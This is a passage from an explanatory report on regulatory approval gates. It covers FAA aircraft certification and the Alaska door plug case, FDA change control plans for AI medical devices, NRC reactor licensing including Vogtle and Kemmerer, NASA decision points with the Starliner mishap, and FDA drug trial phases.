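A bill that a Senate committee approved in July 2026 would require the FAA to state which findings it may delegate and which it should keep, according to AVweb's *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines*. The bill concerns electric air taxis and similar aircraft. Companies and others in that industry have told the GAO, the congressional audit office, that the FAA has too few staff with expertise in electric propulsion. The FAA says it has hired more engineers and moved experienced people to the new technologies. Without that expertise, the FAA could reserve a finding about an electric motor and still have to rely on the manufacturer to tell it whether the motor was safe.

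## Production, changes and withdrawal after approval

An aircraft needs more than a type certificate to enter service. The manufacturer needs approval to build the design in quantity, and every finished aircraft needs its own certificate. After delivery, the manufacturer has to report serious failures, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet.

| Step | What triggers it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
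| Production certificate | An application from the holder of the design approval or its licensee, with an acceptable quality system | The FAA grants it and can suspend or revoke it |
| Airworthiness certificate | A finished aircraft that matches the design and is safe to fly | The owner applies, and the FAA or its delegate issues it |
| Maintenance instructions | Delivery of the aircraft, and any later revision | The manufacturer supplies them |
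| Failure report | The manufacturer's conclusion that a listed failure has occurred, or that a defect could cause one | The manufacturer reports within 24 hours |
| Airworthiness directive | An FAA finding that an unsafe condition exists and is likely in other aircraft of the same design | The FAA issues it, and operators must comply |
| Grounding | An FAA finding that the aircraft should not fly until someone has dealt with the danger | The FAA, or another country's authority in its own airspace |

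### From the design to the finished aircraft

The FAA grants a production certificate based on the manufacturer's quality system, the written procedures for ensuring that each aircraft matches the approved design. The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* require these procedures to cover suppliers, measuring tools, inspections and faulty parts. One manager must have authority over all production. The FAA may inspect the factory and its suppliers, and the manufacturer must tell the FAA immediately about any change that may affect whether its aircraft match the approved design.

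A production certificate reduces what the manufacturer has to prove about each aircraft. Without one, the manufacturer submits a statement that the aircraft conforms, and the FAA must inspect the aircraft before issuing an airworthiness certificate. With one, the applicant is entitled to the airworthiness certificate "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft and the manufacturer must still flight-test it. This makes sense for a factory that builds 40 aircraft a month, but safety then depends on the factory's procedures working without an official present.

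An aircraft's airworthiness certificate transfers with the aircraft to a new owner. It remains valid only while the aircraft stays on the US register and receives the required maintenance. The manufacturer's instructions for continued airworthiness specify this maintenance, including how often to inspect a part and when to replace it.

### Failures in service

Manufacturers must report 13 kinds of failure, including engine failures, fires caused by faulty equipment, and the loss of more than one hydraulic system on a flight. They have 24 hours to report a failure after determining that it is reportable, so a slow investigation can delay the report.

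The regulations set a numerical limit on engine shutdowns in flight for twin-engine aircraft with ETOPS approval, and manufacturers must track how often they happen. If the approval covers routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, the manufacturer must issue whatever service information operators need to keep the worldwide rate at or below one shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours. A fleet of 100 such aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, could have 16 shutdowns a year and stay within the limit. With that many events, the manufacturer and the FAA can soon tell whether an engine is getting worse. They can't monitor one-in-a-billion failures by counting them, so they must look for earlier signs, such as cracks or a failed backup.

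When the FAA finds a danger that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it can issue an airworthiness directive. Under the eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, an operator that ignores a directive breaks the law on every flight. The directive may require an inspection, a repair or a limit on how the aircraft flies. An operator can propose another way to remove the danger, but needs the FAA's approval to use it. If the design has to change, the FAA can require the certificate holder to submit a correction for approval, then make the details of the approved correction available to all operators.

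The FAA usually asks for public comments before it issues a directive, but an urgent directive can take effect as soon as operators receive it. A directive can forbid further flights until the operator has done the required work. The FAA may still allow a flight to a repair base if the aircraft can fly there safely.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing through 14,830 feet near Portland, Oregon, when a door plug blew out. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit opening the airline does not need. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. Safety experts said the accident could have been catastrophic at cruising altitude, where the decompression would have been much stronger (Fortune, 2024).

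The approved design required four bolts to hold the plug in place, but the aircraft had left the factory without them. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets nearby, but did not create the required record. Workers closed the plug the next day, when none of the specialists in that job were on duty. Because there was no record of the opening, no quality inspector checked the plug. Over the following months, it moved upwards with each flight until it came away.

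Michigan Public (2025) reported that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident, but investigators never found the bolts or learned who had closed the plug.

The NTSB named Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers as the probable cause. It also found that the FAA had not ensured that Boeing fixed "repetitive and systemic" problems in how workers removed parts and recorded the work. Boeing had a voluntary safety management system at the time, but the NTSB considered it inadequate and found that it lacked formal FAA oversight.

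More direct FAA control over the last certificate would probably not have helped. The FAA must have issued this one itself, because Boeing had lost the right to issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019. An inspector who relied on the records would have had no reason to check that plug behind the cabin wall.

The day after the accident, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug. It did not yet know whether the fault affected one aircraft or many. On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure, and airlines began flying the aircraft again within days. The 2019 grounding of the MAX had lasted 20 months because Boeing had to redesign MCAS, whereas in 2024 operators could check the bolts and correct any faults they found.

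The NTSB nevertheless recommended redesigning the plug on new aircraft and retrofitting those already in service, according to FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. Better training makes workers less likely to forget the bolts, but a redesigned plug could also reduce the danger when they do.

### Limits on production

The FAA also capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month to make Boeing put quality ahead of speed. In October 2025 it raised the cap to 42. In May 2026 Boeing completed a final review with the FAA for a rate of 47, after testing its production system at that rate, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*.

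Reports differ on whether the cap still exists. AviationPros wrote that the FAA lifted it in October 2025, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described output in May 2026 as still capped at 42. The difference may matter little in practice, since Boeing went through an FAA review before moving to 47. The FAA said its inspectors had reviewed the production lines extensively, but it did not say in its statement what result would have led it to refuse.

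Boeing's chief executive expects to raise the monthly production rate by five aircraft at a time, about six months apart, and eventually reach 63. He says the Renton factory can't build 57 a month with its current safety and quality processes, so Boeing is adding a production line in Everett. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) reported in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* that in July 2026 the company was already studying further increases.

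### Minor and major changes

Manufacturers keep altering aircraft for decades after certification, and the FAA can't review every small change as thoroughly as a large one. The eCFR's *Subpart D—Changes to Type Certificates* therefore classifies a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise.

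For a major change, the applicant must submit data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements, and sign a statement of compliance. Some manufacturers can approve a minor change themselves, by a method the FAA accepts, before they send the agency any data. According to an FAA document, the certificate holder also classifies the change as major or minor. It therefore decides at the outset how much scrutiny to expect.

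Classifying a change as minor or major is separate from testing whether it is "significant" under the changed product rule. A stronger landing gear could be a major change without being significant. Unlike that test, the definition of a minor change does not mention earlier changes, so a manufacturer could make many small changes that each have no appreciable effect but together have a large one.

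People have long argued about the boundary. When the FAA drafted guidance on it, a trade association for replacement-part makers complained that the draft seemed to add uncertainty, according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010).

Software changes are harder to classify as minor or major than changes to metal parts, because the size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect. An engineer can weigh a new bracket and calculate its strength. But when Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser further, the aircraft's weight and structural strength stayed the same. Boeing made that change before certification, so nobody had to classify it, but a reviewer who judged it by the amount of code changed might well have called it minor.

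Retraining a machine-learned component makes the problem worse because it can alter millions of parameters at once, and engineers can't tell from the parameters which behaviour has changed. They have to test the new version, which involves much of the work that classifying a change as minor was meant to avoid. If the developer wants to retrain every month, even a short official review may not finish before the next version is ready.

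### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that analyses scans and other medical data. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can instead describe certain future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another submission, provided that it follows the plan.

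The current guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and updates a version from December 2024. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the criteria that the new version must meet.
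- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The FDA has also proposed guidance on plans for medical devices in general, which was still a draft in May 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that the draft calls for the reason for each change and recommends a table showing which parts of the protocol apply to it. According to another law firm, King & Spalding, the plan should contain only a few specific changes, so a manufacturer can't list every change it might someday want to make.

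A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows one kind of change, retraining on new images from the types of scanner it already supports. For testing, the manufacturer sets aside 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 1,000 that do not, and its developers are not allowed to train the program on any of them.

The protocol requires the program to detect at least 90% of collapsed lungs (its sensitivity) and to leave unflagged at least 85% of X-rays without one (its specificity). To allow for chance, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each measure must reach the minimum. The impact assessment covers the risk that a more sensitive version will raise more false alarms, which the specificity minimum is meant to limit.

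Suppose the retrained program detects 372 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 93%, and correctly leaves 880 of the other 1,000 X-rays unflagged. The lower ends of the two intervals are just above 90% and about 86%, so the manufacturer can release it. If the program detected only 364 collapsed lungs, or 91%, the lower end would be about 88%, and hospitals would have to keep the old version.

The manufacturer then wants to sell the program for use on children. This needs a new submission, even if the program detects 95% of collapsed lungs in children, because the plan covers only retraining for adults. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists new patient populations and corrections for recalls among the changes that appear generally unsuited to these plans. The manufacturer also can't lower the 90% minimum after a disappointing test, because the minimum is part of what the FDA authorised.

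A plan can still let an inadequate version through if the manufacturer can test many versions on the same images. A version whose true sensitivity is only 90% has roughly a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck. If the manufacturer trained 20 such versions and their results were independent, it would have about a 40% chance that at least one passed. The protocol therefore needs to limit how often the developers can use the test images.

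*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The manufacturer made the update under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same overall targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing. For subgroups of patients, the manufacturer instead checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one. Repeatedly comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. If each update were allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity for women, five updates could lose five points without any of them failing the check.

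### Use and monitoring of the plans

Most manufacturers do not yet use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024* reports that 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised that year (16.7%) had one, 15 of them in radiology. The share may have risen since, because the first final guidance came out only in December 2024. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI-enabled devices in all by mid-2025.

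*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises a concern about the safety and effectiveness of programs that keep learning in use, because they could drift away from the version the FDA reviewed. A plan like Fibresolve's deals with this by keeping each program fixed between updates and testing each new version before release.

But a fixed program can also get worse if conditions at the hospital change. Suppose a hospital buys new scanners and the X-ray program's sensitivity falls from 93% to 83%. If the hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs a month, the program will miss an average of 3.4 instead of 1.4. The hospital may not notice two more misses a month unless someone compares the program's results with the final diagnoses. Unlike an engine stopping in flight, which is obvious to the crew, a missed diagnosis can look like an ordinary medical error, so reports of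 device failures may not reveal the problem either.

A manufacturer can include monitoring after release in its modification protocol, but it needs hospitals to supply the diagnoses. It also needs to know which patients the program works poorly for. Of the 168 public device summaries from 2024, only 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, and 73 gave their sex. Without those details, doctors can't tell from the summary whether the manufacturer tested the program on patients like theirs.

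## Permission before irreversible steps in nuclear power and spaceflight

Regulators of reactors and spacecraft put their most important gates just before steps that can't be undone, because a utility can't recover the money it has spent on a half-built reactor and a crew in orbit can't return to the launch pad. A hospital, by contrast, can go back to the old version of its software if it finds that the new one misses too many collapsed lungs.

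A reactor project has two irreversible steps: construction, which commits billions of dollars, and starting the reactor. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, so workers can still remove it before startup. Once a chain reaction begins, the fuel becomes far too radioactive to approach, and an accident could contaminate the surrounding area. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether to let the project proceed before construction and again before the operator loads fuel.

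### Two licences or one

Until 1989, every American reactor needed a construction permit and then an operating licence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC okays fuel loading at new Vogtle unit*. This route still exists under 10 CFR Part 50. A company can apply for the permit with a preliminary design, then submit the final design when it applies for the operating licence. Before issuing the permit, the NRC must have reasonable assurance that any open safety questions will be resolved by the end of construction. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, the permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant requests that approval.

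The risk for the company is that something changes between the construction permit and the operating licence. The Long Island Lighting Company received a construction permit for its Shoreham plant in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC began requiring emergency plans for the area around a plant, and the local county concluded that it could not evacuate Long Island. The NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, but by then the company had agreed to hand the finished plant to the state for closure. The plant had cost about $6 billion and never sold any power commercially.

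*Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1989) created another licensing route by adding Part 52 to the NRC's regulations, under which a company can get a single combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The NRC settles the site, the emergency plan and the safety of the design before construction. It also lists in the licence the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC. These do for a reactor roughly what the certification basis and certification plan do for an aircraft.

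Each entry states a design commitment, a test and a criterion. In a hypothetical entry for a tank that floods the reactor in an emergency, the commitment is that water will flow from the tank by gravity, the test is to open the valves and measure the flow, and the criterion is at least 50 litres per second. If the builders measure 48, they must find the obstruction or ask the NRC to amend the licence.

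The operator may not run the reactor until the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria. Opponents can get a hearing only if they make a credible initial case that the plant fails one of them. Anyone who thinks the licence itself is too weak must file a separate petition, which does not stop fuel loading unless the NRC issues an order with immediate effect. These limits protect the operator from a second Shoreham, but they make it harder to use what people have learned since the NRC issued the licence.

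### Vogtle Unit 3

Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to complete the Part 52 process. It is a Westinghouse AP1000 operated by Southern Nuclear.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2008 | Southern Nuclear applies for combined licences for Units 3 and 4 |
| February 2012 | The NRC issues them |
| March 2013 | Builders pour the reactor's foundation |
| March 2017 | Westinghouse files for bankruptcy |
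| 29 July 2022 | Southern Nuclear reports that all the criteria are complete |
| 3 August 2022 | The NRC finds that the reactor meets them |
| October 2022 | Operators load the fuel |
| March 2023 | The first chain reaction |
| July 2023 | Commercial operation |

The NRC's commissioners approved the licence by four votes to one. Their chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because the licence did not require Southern Nuclear to make the safety changes the NRC expected to order after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The NRC can order changes at a plant it has already licensed, and it did so the following month, but Jaczko wanted the company to commit to them while it still needed the NRC's approval.

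Vogtle Unit 3 had to meet 398 criteria, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone*. Southern Nuclear notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as it completed each one. The NRC based its official finding, published as *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022), mainly on its staff's review of these notices and their inspections of the related work. As in aviation, the regulator relied heavily on the company's records and checked some of the work behind them.

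### Britain's design assessment and hold points

In Britain, a company can ask the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. This optional Generic Design Assessment has three steps, which settle the scope, examine the fundamentals of the design and then review it in detail. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation. It has also issued interim confirmations that list issues to resolve before construction.

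The AP1000 received an interim confirmation in December 2011 with 51 open issues. Westinghouse had no British customer and stopped work on them, then resumed in 2014 and received the full confirmation in 2017. Nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain, so the pause did little harm compared with stopping a project with a workforce already on site.

The confirmation does not allow construction, which needs a nuclear site licence. Its conditions let ONR set hold points, where the company must stop until ONR consents to the next stage. Continuing without consent is an offence. At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, ONR granted the site licence in 2012 and gave separate consent for the first reactor's concrete base in November 2018.

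| Route | Before construction | Before fuel loading | Main risk for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 50 | Permit, often on a preliminary design | Operating licence, on the final design | The NRC rejects something already built |
| US Part 52 | Combined licence | Finding that the plant meets the agreed criteria | Changes to the licensed design may need an amendment |
| Britain | Site licence, often after a design assessment, then consents for stages of the work | ONR's consent | ONR asks for more at a hold point than the company expected |

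At a hold point, ONR can consider things that are hard to write down as criteria years in advance, such as whether the company has enough competent engineers for the next stage. The American list gives the company more certainty, because ONR has more discretion over what to accept.

### Where the delays come from

Neither the NRC's licence review nor its final gate explains the delay at Vogtle, a project that critics of nuclear regulation often cite. Unit 3 entered service seven years late, and the two new units together cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. The NRC took nearly four years to review the licence application, but Southern Nuclear's target of 2016 already allowed for that review. At the final gate, the NRC made its finding five days after the completion notice, and Southern Nuclear then took another ten weeks to start loading fuel.

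Regulation also delays construction. In 2012 NRC inspectors found that the steel reinforcement for Unit 3's foundation did not match the licensed design, and Southern Nuclear needed a licence amendment before it could pour the concrete. Under a Part 50 permit, the company would probably have had more freedom to change such a detail.

In 2021 NRC inspectors found that builders had not properly separated safety-related electrical cables from others, and that Southern Nuclear had been slow to find and correct such problems. Correcting them took months. In this case the regulator did not cause the problem, since a fire that destroyed both a safety system and its backup would be dangerous under any rules.

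Much of the trouble at Vogtle came from starting construction before engineers had finished the detailed drawings. The NRC had approved the design for safety, but builders also need to know where every pipe and bracket goes, and they had to redo work as those details changed. The NRC can therefore settle the safety questions and issue a combined licence before the detailed design is finished.

Factors other than regulation also raised the cost of older American nuclear plants. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, studied five decades of cost data. Indirect costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the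 increase. The division between regulatory and other costs is imprecise, because stricter rules can also require more supervisors.

The French utility EDF said in 2024 that British regulations had forced 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C, which needed 35% more steel and 25% more concrete as a result. These changes must have added to the cost, but EDF also had serious trouble building the same basic reactor without them. It began building one at Flamanville in France in 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late. Faulty welds were among the main causes of the delay.

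### Building before the design is finished

An early permit can lock in a design that nobody has yet shown to be safe. The U.S. Supreme Court (1961) considered this argument in a case about Fermi 1, an experimental reactor on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, had issued a provisional construction permit on condition that the company prove the final design safe before operating the reactor. Three labour unions objected, and two dissenting justices agreed with them that once a company has spent millions, the agency is under pressure to approve the reactor, because no agency wants to be responsible for a useless one.

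The majority upheld the permit. It replied that the company was building at its own risk and that the law barred the Commission from considering the company's investment when deciding on the operating licence. The Court would not assume that officials would break that rule.

A hypothetical example shows why a company might risk building before its design is finished. Suppose that replacing a doubtful safety feature would cost $50 million before construction but $1 billion afterward, and that waiting to finish the design would cost $360 million. If there is a 20% chance that the regulator will reject the feature, building now has an expected cost of $200 million. Waiting has an expected cost of $370 million, which is the $360 million plus 20% of $50 million. Building now has the lower expected cost unless the chance of rejection is above about 38%.

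Once the company builds the plant, though, a later refusal would cost $1 billion instead of $50 million. Officials may be legally required to ignore that cost, but they will know about it when they decide whether the evidence is good enough. The Byron plant in Illinois shows that a late refusal is possible but hard to sustain. In January 1984, when the plant was nearly finished, an NRC licensing board refused it an operating licence because the board lacked confidence in the quality of the construction work. The board approved the plant that October, after an appeal and further evidence.

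The same dispute has returned with TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, a 345-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The company applied for a Part 50 permit in March 2024, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued it on 9 March 2026. In its notice, *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit* (2026), the commission finds reasonable assurance that safety questions "will be satisfactorily resolved by the completion of construction". Construction had officially begun by 24 April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026), but the plant still needs an operating licence.

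Kemmerer relies on several barriers that together are meant to hold in radioactive material, instead of a conventional containment building. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, objected that adding a containment building later would be impractical if the NRC found these barriers inadequate. The best reply is that TerraPower knows this and has good reason to settle the question early. It could also have asked the NRC to approve particular features in the permit, which would have reduced its risk but required more review at the start.

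A permit does not always lead straight to construction. In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a plant with four gas-cooled reactors that the chemical company Dow has proposed in Texas. According to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*, Dow has not decided whether to build it, and its partner X-energy still has to finalise the reactor design. If X-energy completes the design before anyone pours concrete, most of the lock-in argument no longer applies.

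The NRC has added a third set of rules, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). It is optional and leaves Parts 50 and 52 in place. The older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so other designs need many exemptions. Part 53 applies to any type of reactor and lets designers use risk analysis to work out many of the safety requirements. Companies can still choose between two separate licences and one combined licence. As before, a construction permit does not approve design features unless the applicant asks, and a combined licence requires the NRC's finding before operation.

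Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that NRC officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and think the new rules could halve the cost of applying. But the NRC staff finished their technical review of Kemmerer in less than 18 months under Part 50, according to the American Public Power Association, so future reviews of that length will not by themselves show that Part 53 shortened the process.

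### NASA's six decision points

NASA has no outside regulator for most of its missions. It divides a project into phases and holds a key decision point before each one, labelled with the letter of the phase it opens.

| Decision point | Phase it opens | Main reviews beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A | Developing the concept and technology | Mission concept review |
| B | Preliminary design | Reviews of the requirements and of the mission or system definition |
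| C | Final design and manufacture | Preliminary design review |
| D | Assembly, testing and launch | Critical design review and system integration review |
| E | Operations | Operational readiness review and flight or mission readiness review |
| F | Closing the mission down | Decommissioning review |

NASA separates reviews from decisions. In a review, engineers examine the work, and an independent board reports on whether the project is ready. A senior official then decides whether to approve the next phase, approve it with conditions, ask for more work or end the project. For the most expensive projects, that official is NASA's associate administrator, its most senior civil servant.

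NASA commits the most money at decision point C, because it then promises Congress a cost and a launch date. Later, during phase C, reviewers use the critical design review to check whether the detailed design is ready for full-scale manufacture. NASA holds decision point E before launch, although it counts the launch as part of phase D. Before a crewed flight, managers use the flight readiness review to go through the remaining problems and accept or refuse the risks.

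### Boeing's Starliner

NASA took a different approach with Boeing's Starliner. In 2014 it gave fixed-price contracts to Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for $2.6 billion, to develop spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The companies designed and owned the spacecraft. NASA reviewed them at agreed milestones and had to certify each before routine flights. For Starliner, the last major test was a flight with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams.

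NASA's managers approved the crewed launch with several problems unresolved. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the small steering thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. Thrusters then failed on that flight and again on the second uncrewed flight in 2022. Investigators often stopped before finding the root cause, and applied a fix or accepted the failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat.

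Engineers had also found a helium leak after an earlier launch attempt and judged it tolerable. While studying the leak, they learned that Starliner lacked the required backups for the burn that brings it out of orbit. SpaceQ (2026) reports that this flaw had been in the design since early development. NASA and Boeing worked out another way to perform the burn and went ahead with the launch.

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and the crew no longer had full control of the spacecraft's movement. Starliner could not dock until controllers and crew had recovered some of the thrusters, and they eventually recovered four of the five. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module leaked during the mission.

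Both uncrewed flights had returned safely, but this was very weak evidence that the next one would. A spacecraft with a 77% chance of being lost on each flight would survive two flights about 5% of the time. NASA required a risk of no more than one loss of crew in 270 missions. Showing that by flights alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 800 flights without a loss. Nearly all the evidence therefore had to come from analysis and ground tests, including the thermal qualification that NASA had left open.

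NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner. Some of those involved felt that they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. In August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. It landed safely in September, but a thruster in the crew module failed on the way down, leaving no backup for the one remaining thruster on that axis of control. Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

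NASA published its investigation of the Starliner flight in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. That category includes the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident that costs at least $2 million. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Starliner's problems had cost the government about $200 million.

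The investigators named three root causes. NASA's hands-off approach had left it knowing too little about the spacecraft, Boeing's systems engineering had let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range, and NASA's commercial crew programme had accepted more risk because it wanted two working providers. The hands-off approach can't be a complete explanation, since SpaceX has carried crews under the same programme since 2020. It probably did more harm with Boeing because Boeing's spacecraft had more problems for NASA to miss.

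NASA wanted two providers, so it had a stake in approving the spacecraft it was certifying. The FAA does not have this conflict of interest because it does not need any particular airliner. Launch deadlines made NASA's conflict worse. In 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch, which left little time for a long investigation of the thrusters.

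NASA now says it will not fly another crew until engineers understand and correct the technical causes and the propulsion system is fully qualified. As of September 2026, NASA planned an uncrewed flight for December or January to test changes that should keep the thrusters cooler, with astronauts to follow by 2028. Boeing will not finish redesigning the thruster valves until after the uncrewed flight. Unless NASA adds another test flight, the new valves will first fly with a crew aboard, and NASA will have to rely on ground tests for evidence that they work.

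## Medicines and automated vehicles, where exposure grows in steps

Regulators of medicines and automated vehicles use gates to limit how many people face the risk while evidence accumulates. A spacecraft's first crew faces the full risk of the flight, but a drug company can give a new medicine to 20 people before it gives it to 2,000, and a robotaxi company can test a few cars with safety drivers before it carries the public.

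Suppose a drug seriously harms one person in 20. A first trial on 80 people would have a 98% chance of revealing at least one case, and would harm about four people. Starting with 3,000 people would harm about 150. But small trials miss rare harms. If the drug harms one person in 1,000, a trial of 80 has only an 8% chance of revealing a case, while a trial of 3,000 has a 95% chance. If it harms one in 10,000, even the larger trial would probably miss the harm, and about 100 people would be harmed if a million took the drug.

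### Two disasters that shaped American drug law

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. The company had tested its flavour but not its toxicity, and the product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required a safety test. The FDA could act against the product only because "elixir" on the label implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

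Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. An application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a drug could go on sale because a reviewer was slow.

Thalidomide, a sedative, then caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the American application because she found the evidence inadequate, but the company had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, which the law barely controlled. The 1962 amendments required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval and to show in controlled studies that a drug worked. They also gave the FDA authority over the trials.

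### From animal tests to sale

A company first studies a drug in cells and animals, then sends the results and its plans for human trials to the FDA in an investigational new drug application. The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* allows the trial to begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. A small trial can therefore still begin without the FDA's explicit approval, which is now required before a drug can be sold.

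| Stage | What it tests | People exposed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Toxicity and effects in cells and animals | None | The company, or the FDA by blocking the first human trial |
| Phase 1 | Side effects at rising doses, and how the body handles the drug | Usually 20 to 80 | The company, the FDA or the ethics board overseeing the trial |
| Phase 2 | Whether the drug works against the disease, and its common short-term risks | Usually no more than several hundred | The same |
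| Phase 3 | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | Several hundred to several thousand | The same |
| Marketing review | All the evidence, the factory and the label | No new group | The FDA, by refusing approval |
| Post-market study | Rare and long-term harms | Everyone who takes the drug | The company or the FDA, by withdrawing it |

The FDA can stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold. In Phase 1, it can do so if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running the trial are unqualified, or if the company has supplied too little information to assess the risks. In Phases 2 and 3, it can also stop a trial whose design clearly can't meet its objectives, because exposing patients to risk for useless data is itself a harm.

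During a hold, nobody new may start taking the drug, and patients already on it should stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. The FDA has 30 days to answer once the company sends a complete response, and the company has to wait for that answer even if it is late.

Companies do not need FDA approval to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, or from Phase 2 to Phase 3. One application can cover several phases, and the phases may overlap. The FDA offers companies a meeting at the end of Phase 2, but its advice is not binding unless it also imposes a clinical hold. The company usually decides whether to continue, and because Phase 3 is expensive, it has a strong reason to abandon a drug that looks ineffective.

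### How many drugs get through

The trade association BIO and two data firms tracked 9,704 drug programmes in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). They found that 52.0% of programmes advanced from Phase 1, 28.9% from Phase 2 and 57.8% from Phase 3, and that the FDA approved 90.6% of those that applied. The chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval is the product of these rates:

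0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079, or 7.9%.

Of 1,000 drug programmes that enter Phase 1, about 520 reach Phase 2, 150 reach Phase 3, 87 apply for approval and 79 get it. The final gate therefore stops only eight of the 921 that fail. It still matters, because companies would have less reason to run large trials, or to drop a drug after bad results, if they could sell it without approval.

Other estimates differ. *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) puts the overall rate at 13.8%, using a method that fills in phases missing from the databases. The FDA's public page *Step 3* puts the share of drugs that move on from Phase 3 at only 25–30%, about half of BIO's figure. These figures depend heavily on which years and drugs are included, and on whether a drug tested against two diseases counts once or twice.

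### Accelerated approval and Makena

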